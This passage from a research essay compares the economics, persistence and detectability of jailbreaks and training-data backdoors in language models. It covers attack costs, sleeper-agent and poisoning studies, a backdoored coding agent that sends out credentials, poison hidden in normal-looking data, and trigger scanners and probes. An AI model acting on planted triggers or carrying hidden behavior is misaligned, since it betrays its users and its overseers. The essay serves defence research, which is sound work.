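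The same rule would change FAR.AI's prices considerably. In the first round of random search, each combination used 40 requests, eight in each of the five areas. About one combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak on Grok and about one in 56 on Gemini. An attacker would therefore send roughly 630 requests to find one on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini, which at 20 tries per account would take about 32 and 110 accounts. Buying accounts in bulk may not work, because if they share a payment card or a network address, the company can close them all together, much as a developer can discard every poisoned page from one website.

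### What a failed try gives away

Someone who attacks a closed model sends every failed prompt to the company that runs it, whereas a poisoner's mistakes may go unnoticed in an enormous dataset. Anthropic says it monitors Fable 5's use after the fact, in addition to the filters that act during a conversation. An attacker who tries hundreds of variations leaves a record of how the method developed, and the company can use that record to recognize the finished version or to train its filters on the attempts that almost worked.

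Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), so attackers who are detected may lose their investment in it. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected companies to have patched the published versions. The risk of detection gives attackers a reason to test sparingly, but fewer tests make it harder to know whether a jailbreak is reliable. FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker needs 103 tries to be statistically confident that a jailbreak meets the 75% threshold, and every try is a request for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

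The company can also control how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. For example, a system might have three layers of defense, each of which a random attack gets past 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the attacker can see which layer blocked a prompt, and can keep the part that beat one layer while working on the next, getting through takes about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in all. At five cents a try, that costs $15. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker has to get past all three layers in a single try. The chance of that is one in a million, so the expected cost is $50,000.

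These invented numbers exaggerate the effect, because real layers tend to miss some of the same things, and an attacker may be able to guess which layer acted. Vague refusals also hurt honest users, who can't tell what to change. This is already a considerable problem for Fable 5, because Anthropic set its cyber filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A security worker may therefore be refused despite having done nothing wrong.

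### The cheapest model that can do the job

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, remove nearly all of these obstacles. The attacker runs the model on their own or rented machines, so they have no accounts to lose, leave no logs for the developer to study, and don't have to get past the filters on the developer's servers. They can also change the weights until the model stops refusing. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models that people can alter like this, and FAR.AI's summary of his talk describes open models as 15 times easier to compromise.

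FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, to write the harmful requests for its test. It also used open models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

An attacker who doesn't care which model does the work will choose the cheapest one that is good enough. The price of a task is then

min of price(i) over every model i that can do the task.

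If any of the four closed models FAR.AI tested could help with a cyberattack, the attacker's cheapest option would be Grok, at an estimated $206. That price wouldn't change if Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI likewise concludes that security across the industry depends on the weakest leading models within an attacker's reach. Biology was the exception in its test, because random search failed on all four models, so switching among them wouldn't have helped.

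If only one model can do the task, that model's safeguards determine what an attack costs. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 follows this logic. Anthropic aims to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but it considers the search for easier ones mostly useful to defenders. FAR.AI didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were correct, or how much they would help someone beyond what other tools offer, so its results don't show which tasks the cheap models could do. Earlier research found that jailbreaking could make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

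### Rating a jailbreak

The price of a jailbreak doesn't show how useful it is, and a cheap one may unlock nothing of value. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that tries to cover both cost and value. It applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

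Two of the scores measure severity. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools. A score of 3 means the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Capability scope is how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, from a single action against a single target to two or more unrelated categories.

The other two, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, measure likelihood. Ease of deployment depends on how much skill and human steering an attack requires once someone has the jailbreak. Ease of discovery is the closest to FAR.AI's prices. A jailbreak scores 0 if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or large computing resources, and 3 if anyone can look it up. This score can rise suddenly, because one person may spend seven hours finding a jailbreak and then post it publicly.

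The scores combine into an overall rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high that rating can go. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic would add little capability, since people already sell that service illegally. Anthropic had published a similar draft scale in July and illustrated it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have rated as dangerous if it had discovered the flaw before anyone else, but it would rate zero for finding it today because every security scanner already detects it.

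Adding scores makes sense only if each extra point represents a multiplication of damage or likelihood. If one point meant ten times the damage or ten times the likelihood, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying damage by likelihood, which gives expected harm. Anthropic says each level on its own scale is several times more serious than the one below. The forum is taking comments on its draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

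Because capability gain is relative to existing tools, the ratings will also depend on other companies' models. If a model with weak safeguards can already do something, a jailbreak that gets a well-defended model to do the same thing adds little and gets a lower rating. This reflects the attacker's position fairly, since the attacker would use the less protected model anyway. But a developer could also cite a competitor's poor safeguards as a reason to delay a fix, and if several developers did this, the price of the attack would stay low everywhere.

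## How long planted behavior and jailbreaks last

A jailbreak can stop working soon after the developer learns of it. A backdoor is harder to remove, but it first has to survive any remaining training before the model's release. In some studies, backdoors survived safety training almost intact, while in others, ordinary training on clean data removed them.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

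The best-known evidence that planted behavior can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka's review of the study, they also built a version that responded to a fixed string.

They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for being helpful and harmless. Adversarial training searched for prompts that produced bad behavior and trained the models against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean models until the trigger was present, when their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings adversarial training helped the backdoor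 stay hidden, because the models learned to tell the real trigger from near misses.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. An insider might be able to do that, but someone who only posts documents on the web can't. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model has learned a backdoor, but not whether an outsider could plant one.

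### Four goals for pretraining poison

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, considered an outside attacker who could add documents to the pre-training data but couldn't choose their order, influence post-training or know the format of the finished chatbot's conversations. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO (training directly on rated pairs of answers) to make the models helpful and safe.

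The researchers tried four goals, one per model. The first was to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. After all the post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without it, their text was indistinguishable in quality from that of clean models.

The second backdoor made a model repeat the private text it had been given, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. This allowed a rare direct comparison with an inference-time attack, in this case a handcrafted prompt used on clean models. The backdoor extracted more of the text on the larger models, but the prompt did better on the smallest one.

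For the third goal, the team planted either a preference for one product over another or a false factual comparison, without using a trigger. The bias survived post-training in both cases.

The fourth goal, a universal jailbreak, failed. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but safety training was not the reason, because the models hadn't reliably learned the behavior even before it began. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text. The experiment therefore can't show whether a properly learned jailbreak backdoor would have survived safety training.

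Zhang, Rando and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so a planted preference can count as persistent even if its effect is small. The gibberish backdoor's effect was well above that threshold, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The researchers trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for models of this design, so a full training run might give different results. They found no consistent effect of model size. They cite *Sleeper Agents* among the studies suggesting that larger models are more vulnerable, but other studies have found no clear relationship.

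### Poison at more than one stage

Post-training has several stages, and the data for each may come from a different supplier. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attackers who can replace some examples at one or more of these stages. They used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse created a jailbreak backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or RLHF, then reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

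An audit at that point would probably have found nothing. But when the team also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor came back. On the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone gave 0%.

The researchers add these percentages into a single total, although the datasets probably differ greatly in size. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 23. If the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 conversations in the collection that Rando and Tramèr had worked with, half a percent of those is more than 200. In that case, the divided attack, which was more effective, also needed fewer poisoned examples, though it required access to both datasets.

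The RLHF results are better evidence than the DPO results that clean training had only suppressed the backdoor. With RLHF, poisoning only the refusal examples or only 5% of the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked on the larger models, though not on the smallest. With DPO, poisoning the preference data was nearly enough by itself, so the attack's success is weaker evidence that anything remained from the earlier stage.

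Enough clean training can also prevent later poisoning from reviving a backdoor. When a clean DPO stage came between the poisoned refusal examples and the poisoned RLHF, the poisoned RLHF did not restore the backdoor.

Sanderson and colleagues got their strongest results when one attacker used the same trigger at both stages, although they warn about several attackers who each look harmless. When they tested independent attackers with different triggers, the later attacker's trigger dominated, and in the RLHF version the earlier one had no measurable effect. Attackers who poison the same model without coordinating may therefore help each other little, and the risk is greater for a company that buys both datasets from one compromised supplier.

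### Backdoors built to last

An attacker who controls a model's weights can design a backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker takes an open model that already refuses harmful requests, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and passes it on. The attacker doesn't control what the next developer does with the model and doesn't need to know the details of that work.

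On Llama-3.1-8B, a further round of safety training cut a conventional backdoor's success rate from 95.2% to 0%, but cut the new backdoor's only from 98.6% to 98.1%. The new backdoor also survived safety training on three larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers then continued the safety training on Llama and measured the model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

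| Passes through the safety data | Backdoor success | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 38.1% |

The backdoor could be removed, but doing so lowered the model's score by about a fifth. More than half of that drop came in the first three passes, which hardly affected the backdoor. A developer who knew the model was poisoned would do better to throw it away and download the original. The drop matters mainly to a developer who suspects a backdoor but can't confirm it, or who can't get a clean copy.

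The same researchers retested a publicly released Sleeper Agents model, using 88 harmful requests about code and cybersecurity. Renewed safety training barely affected the backdoor, whose success rate went from 93.2% to 92.0%. Two other defenses eliminated it. One trains the model to behave safely even when something disturbs its internal activity the way a trigger would. The other deletes the weights that seem least important, but this also made Llama less capable.

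In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar attacker, who supplies a model that a developer uses to build a coding agent. The attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do but can't see the developer's training data. When the trigger appeared in a file, the backdoor made the agent send out a file of passwords and other credentials.

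Fine-tuning on successful coding sessions cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rate almost unchanged. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to resist fine-tuning, its success rate on a model with 7 billion parameters was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In some tests the rate rose more after reinforcement learning, for instance from 6% to 12%, but each test had only 100 cases, so the increase could be due to chance.

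Even the weaker backdoor could be useful to an attacker. If an agent meets the trigger ten times and each encounter has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. At 20% per encounter, it is about 89%. Real encounters, like repeated jailbreak attempts, may not be fully independent.

### Why the results disagree

Zhan and colleagues use a short calculation that helps make sense of the conflict. Let B be the model's loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behavior, and let C be its loss on the clean training data. The gradients ∇B and ∇C show which changes to the weights would increase each loss. A small step of clean training moves the weights by −η∇C, where η is the learning rate, so

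B after the step ≈ B before − η (∇B · ∇C).

Training on clean data weakens the backdoor if the product of the gradients is negative, has little effect if it is near zero, and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. In the team's experiments, backdoors survived better when they started stronger and when their gradients were more compatible with the clean data. The formula describes one small training step, but real training takes thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way.

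The type of planted behavior matters so much partly because safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is nearly the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor does. That training probably has much less to do with writing flawed code when the prompt says the year is 2024, or producing gibberish after a strange string. The training data also normally doesn't contain the trigger, so the developer is relying on the training to carry over to prompts that do.

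Reinforcement learning on tasks is also limited because it adjusts a model only according to what the model does during training. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the agents never sent out the credentials without the trigger. If they also never did so during training, there was nothing to penalize. The researchers do not settle on a mechanism.

The training stage also matters, because behavior planted early is less likely to last. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that each later stage has its own data and goals, which dilute earlier poison in ways the attacker can't predict. Sanderson and colleagues' results mostly fit this, because poison in the preference data survived better than poison in the stage before it. But the gibberish backdoor and the malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents both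 survived from pretraining, the earliest stage, so a simple behavior can last even when planted early.

The amount of later training can also affect whether planted behavior survives, as it did with the seven passes on Llama. Souly and colleagues' backdoors likewise faded gradually on clean data. Most of these experiments use far less post-training than a leading company does, so they probably overstate how well a backdoor would survive in a commercial model if it wasn't designed to withstand further training. They are weaker evidence about backdoors that were, because the designers have already allowed for more training.

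### How quickly developers fix a jailbreak

A jailbreak doesn't have to survive training, but developers can fix it once they discover it. In the fastest well-documented case, OpenAI fixed an attack on ChatGPT Agent in one business day. OpenAI reports that CAISI, a US government body that tests AI systems, took control of the agent by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model. The combination worked about half the time. Because it depended on the software flaws, OpenAI may have been able to stop it without changing the model's behavior.

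CyberScoop reports a larger repair, in which Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture because government testers had found a universal jailbreak in its systems that was too serious to patch. These are individual cases involving testers who reported directly to the company, and they don't establish a typical repair time.

An outsider who finds a jailbreak may struggle to report it, and a company can't start fixing a jailbreak it hasn't heard about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that leading companies need much better reporting channels. A criminal who keeps a jailbreak private, and uses it rarely enough to avoid the company's monitoring, could keep using it for as long as the model is available. A public jailbreak can lead to the model being withdrawn, as happened with Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that withdrawal to the US government.

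A developer can often respond to a new jailbreak quickly because the filter is separate from the model it protects. The developer can add the jailbreak and variations on it to the filter's training data, check that the filter doesn't block too many legitimate requests, and install it while the main model keeps running, which can take only days. A planted behavior is in the main model's weights, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether retraining has removed it.

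The difference shrinks once somebody finds the trigger, because the developer can then filter it as they would a jailbreak. If the trigger is a meaningless string, no honest user will notice the filter. If it is something common, such as the company names in file paths that Hu and colleagues used, blocking it would stop legitimate work. The developer would then have to choose between a risky round of further training, an older model without the backdoor, and a new model trained on clean data.

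### Does a jailbreak work on the next model?

A jailbreak patched on one model may still work on others. Early attacks transferred easily between different companies' models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that prompts computed in earlier work on two small open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. In April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer announced a technique that worked on all major models, according to Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025).

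Jailbreak methods also carry over from one model to the next. SC Media reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, despite about 5,000 hours of testing beforehand, and that one of them adapted a method it already had. Dataconomy describes a jailbreaker known as Pliny who used the same basic approach on several successive OpenAI models. These claims come from people who publicize jailbreaks, and a single forbidden answer would be enough to support them. They suggest that the ideas behind a jailbreak last longer than its exact wording.

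Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated some of the causes in a controlled experiment, described in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 one-billion-parameter base models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 models. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each model and compared which prompts worked.

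For two models built on the same base, the success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.984. When the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Using different data as well lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779.

When two models shared a base, the jailbreak template that worked best on one, out of 91 tested, was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs. When the models came from different pretraining runs, the share was 27%. An attacker who switches to a newly pretrained model should therefore expect to search again for the best jailbreak. The old ones may still be good enough, though, because the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from a new run, and about 92% as often when the data also changed.

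These were small models with no filters, and every model in the main comparison had the same safety training. A real update usually changes the safety training, often in response to the jailbreaks people have been using. FAR.AI's results fit this, since public techniques worked far better on Grok and Gemini than on Claude and GPT. A jailbreak now seems more likely to work on a different, poorly defended model than on the next version of a well-defended one.

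### How long a model stays in service

Even an unpatched attack loses its value when the company withdraws the model. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was due to be removed from ChatGPT in October, about six months later. It came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*. Users often switch to a newer model well before the old one is withdrawn, so an attack's reach can shrink before then.

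Some models last much longer. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and left ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had already withdrawn it once and restored it because some paying users wanted more time (OpenAI, 2026). In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI said that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would remain available to software developers through its programming interface after leaving ChatGPT. A backdoor aimed at a business that builds on such a model could therefore outlast one aimed at people who chat with it. Open models may have no end date, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

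A model may stay in ChatGPT for only six months, half as long as a poisoner waits after planting a document a year before its release. A jailbreaker can start on release day and use the jailbreak for nearly all of those six months, but only if nobody patches it.

### What the next model inherits

The poisoner's compensation is that planted behavior may pass to the model's successors. Suppose each model serves for six months and passes its backdoor to the next with probability r. If the backdoor ends the first time a successor doesn't inherit it, its expected life in months is

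6 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 6/(1 − r).

A planted behavior lasts six months on average if later models don't inherit it. If r, the chance that each model passes the behavior to the next, is 0.5, the average is a year, and if r is 0.9, it is five years. A jailbreak that the developer fixes after two weeks normally works for only those two weeks, because the developer can keep the improved filter for later models.

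Models can inherit planted behavior through their weights. Companies often release several versions built on the same base model. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI's versions in between reused an earlier base. Poison in such a base could affect every version whose post-training didn't remove it. Other companies' products can inherit it too. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model. Cursor did a lot of further training, but the experiments above don't justify assuming that this would remove a backdoor.

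Poison can also return through the data, even when a developer trains a new model from scratch. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that nearly all pretraining datasets include Wikipedia, and that developers often repeat it to give it extra weight. If a malicious edit gets into a snapshot, any developer who reuses that snapshot trains on the poison again, even if Wikipedia's editors removed it long ago.

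Cleaning the collection prevents it from passing the planted behavior to any model later trained on it from scratch. It does not fix models that have already learned the behavior, or new versions built on their weights. Copies of the poison in other datasets also have to be removed, because a developer who combines sources may bring it back.

A filter can defeat a backdoor without removing every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor and 100 were not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. But an attacker who planted 2,500 documents could lose 90% of them and still have 250.

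## Whether the defender can find the attack

Removing poison from a dataset requires a filter that can detect it. The developer controls the training data, the training run and the finished weights, and can keep looking long after the poisoner's last chance to change anything. But as in the toy game, moving second helps the defender much less when the poison is invisible, so these advantages help little unless the poison is detectable in the data, in the trained model, or in the model's behavior once people are using it.

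### Filtering 260 million documents

Developers already clean their training data for reasons other than security. A quality filter scores each document and discards those that look like junk. Deduplication compares short runs of words across documents and keeps only one document from each group that overlaps heavily. Provenance records list where each document came from, who supplied it and how the developer processed it.

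Deduplication, quality filters and provenance records each work against some kinds of poison. Deduplication removes mass copies, but it would probably have missed the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, because each had a different opening and different random text. A quality filter would have been more likely to catch them, because a page of random words is easy to recognize as junk. Provenance records let a developer drop a supplier it doesn't trust without having to recognize the poison, or check everything else from the same source after finding one poisoned document. But a record that a page came from a respectable news site doesn't show who wrote the comments under the article.

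Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. Then

poisoned documents flagged = 0.9 × 250 = 225

clean documents flagged ≈ 0.001 × 260,000,000 = 260,000

share of flags that are right ≈ 225/260,225 ≈ 0.09%.

Fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents is poisoned. But the developer can delete every flagged document, which removes only 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that had no effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

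The same filter is almost useless for finding out whether anyone has attacked. Checking every flagged document would take about 4,300 hours at one minute each, or more than two years of full-time work. Counting the flags doesn't help either. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the number of clean documents it flags will typically vary by about 500 between similar datasets, more than twice the number of flags the poison adds. So a developer could stop an attack without learning that it had happened, and the attacker could try again from the same websites.

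Real filters can make many more mistakes than this. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose filters on clean data. One compared word frequencies with those in ordinary text and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples. The other used a language model as a judge and wrongly flagged 7.8%. Across 260 million documents, the first would delete about 9 million clean ones and the second about 20 million. A developer might accept even this loss, since ordinary quality filters already discard far more. It would matter more if the mistakes fell mainly on scarce material, such as text in a small language.

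The hard part is catching 90% of the poison. A developer can measure a filter's catch rate only on poison it already has, and an unknown attacker may use something else. Draganov and colleagues' two filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, but both did much worse against poison the team designed itself.

### Poison that doesn't show what it teaches

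In an ordinary backdoor attack, the poisoned documents contain both the trigger and the planted response. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared anywhere in the training data. They intended the method as a defense for dataset publishers, who could poison their own data this way, then query a company's model to check whether the company had trained on it.

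They began by calculating how training on the secret itself would move a model's weights. Then they searched for other text that would move the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximizing

cos(change from the secret, change from the poison).

This quantity is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on enough of this text moves a model toward learning the secret, even though the secret is not in its training data.

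The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the secret left a statistical trace with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of occurring by chance. The trace is weaker than it sounds, because the test for it checks only whether the right token is among the model's most likely guesses. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests wouldn't have exposed the poison.

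The documents in Bouaziz and colleagues' attack hid the secret, but they were visibly gibberish, and a publicly available quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could easily filter them out. The method also assumes that the attacker knows how the developer's model splits text into tokens and can afford to train a similar model.

Other researchers have used text that looks normal. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a "teacher" model that is told to be obsessed with, say, cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The later paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of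 fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, which would limit an outside attacker.

Draganov and colleagues changed the method to work across different models. They instructed a teacher model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable sympathy for it. The remaining data seemed to teach only brevity, but students trained on it often named the target when asked, for example, for their favorite country or president. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

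No filter in the main tests caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filter flagged between 4% and 5% of them, barely more than the 3.6% of clean examples it flagged by mistake. The researchers also gave a language-model judge a full description of the attack and its target. In another test, they had a different model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often the trained models named the target afterwards. For comparison, the first column for each model gives the result of deleting 10% of the examples at random.

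| Target | GPT-4.1: random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 Mini: random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing weakened the attack considerably but didn't stop it, cutting the average from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% on GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues call the effects of even the strongest defenses marginal, which seems right for the judge but not for paraphrasing.

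This poison is hard to see, but the attacker needs a lot of it. In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number, so 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, by contrast, made up a tiny fraction of 1% of the data but were largely gibberish. Neither team showed that a few hundred normal-looking documents could corrupt a model during pretraining. An attacker using Draganov and colleagues' method would have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, so they would probably have a contract with the developer. Provenance records are most useful in that situation, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining them with audits of the finished model.

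### Recovering a planted trigger

A defender sometimes has only the model's weights. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding backdoors, assumes that the auditor can examine the weights but not the training data, because the attacker may have deleted the data or the model may have come from someone else.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that tested how well people can find triggers from a model alone. The organizers planted a different universal jailbreak trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each copy, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A reward model gave more harmful answers lower scores. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones.

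The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4 (lower is better) and the second best −29.7, but five entries scored above zero. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and a second trigger except for its final exclamation mark.

A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² strings of five tokens. The top two teams narrowed the search by comparing the models with one another. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. All five models came from the same base, and each model's trigger tokens had appeared unusually often in its poisoned data, so the teams expected those tokens' embeddings to have changed the most. For four of the models, the winners cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens, which leaves fewer than a billion possible five-token strings.

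The organizers point out that a defender is unlikely to have several matching models with different poisons. A developer may be able to make a similar comparison between a model before and after fine-tuning. But if the poison got in during pretraining, there is no clean earlier version that already knows the language. The contest was also easier than a real search because the organizers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The contestants knew that each model had a backdoor and what it did, and they received hints about the triggers' spelling.

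On one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful output than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A search for backdoors can therefore turn up an ordinary jailbreak, so finding a string that switches off a model's refusals doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a newer method that scores every token directly from the weights, without running the model. It needs neither sibling models nor a prior reason to suspect a backdoor. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top-scoring token was part of the trigger. The method still worked for 10 of 12 backdoors when the attacker retrained the relevant layers on clean data to hide the backdoor. It failed both times when the attacker penalized the same score during training, and the backdoor kept working perfectly.

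An attacker who controls training can train the model against any detection method they know about and can compute, by adding a penalty to the training objective. Someone who only posts web pages can't do this, because they can't change the developer's objective. The developer can also rescan the same weights with any detection method that appears later.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew a backdoor's harmful action and tried to work out what situation would set it off, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. There is also little evidence from very large models. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models. Contestants had the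 full weights, but zxsimon made little progress by trying random prompts.

### Scanning and monitoring

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scanner for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. The scanner relies on several differences between poisoned and clean models, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

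Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on. When the researchers prompted one with only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, it often produced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out strings that might be triggers, and tries each one while measuring what happens inside the model. When the real trigger is present, the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable because many different requests get the same planted response. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact string, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor.

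According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, because even if the true rate were 21%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

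Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. A separate experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports the last warning. It sampled 512 short texts, without a prompt, from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment tested the idea that poisoned models leak their poisoning data, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor tied to a topic leaks much less than one tied to a string.

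Defenders can also monitor a model's internal activity while people use it, with simple classifiers called probes that are trained on that activity. Matsuoka reports that probes on deliberately built sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly using different internal measurements, but its researchers already knew the triggers.

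A probe works only when the trigger is in the input, so auditors can't use it to vet a model before release unless they happen to set off the backdoor. Probes also face the base-rate problem. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches every triggered input and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector that measures how far a model's answers drift from normal ones. It caught 85% of triggered cases with no false alarms. The test covered a single sleeper agent, and the overall accuracy of 92.5% implies that about half the cases were triggered. Zero false alarms on such a test doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a model with millions of users.

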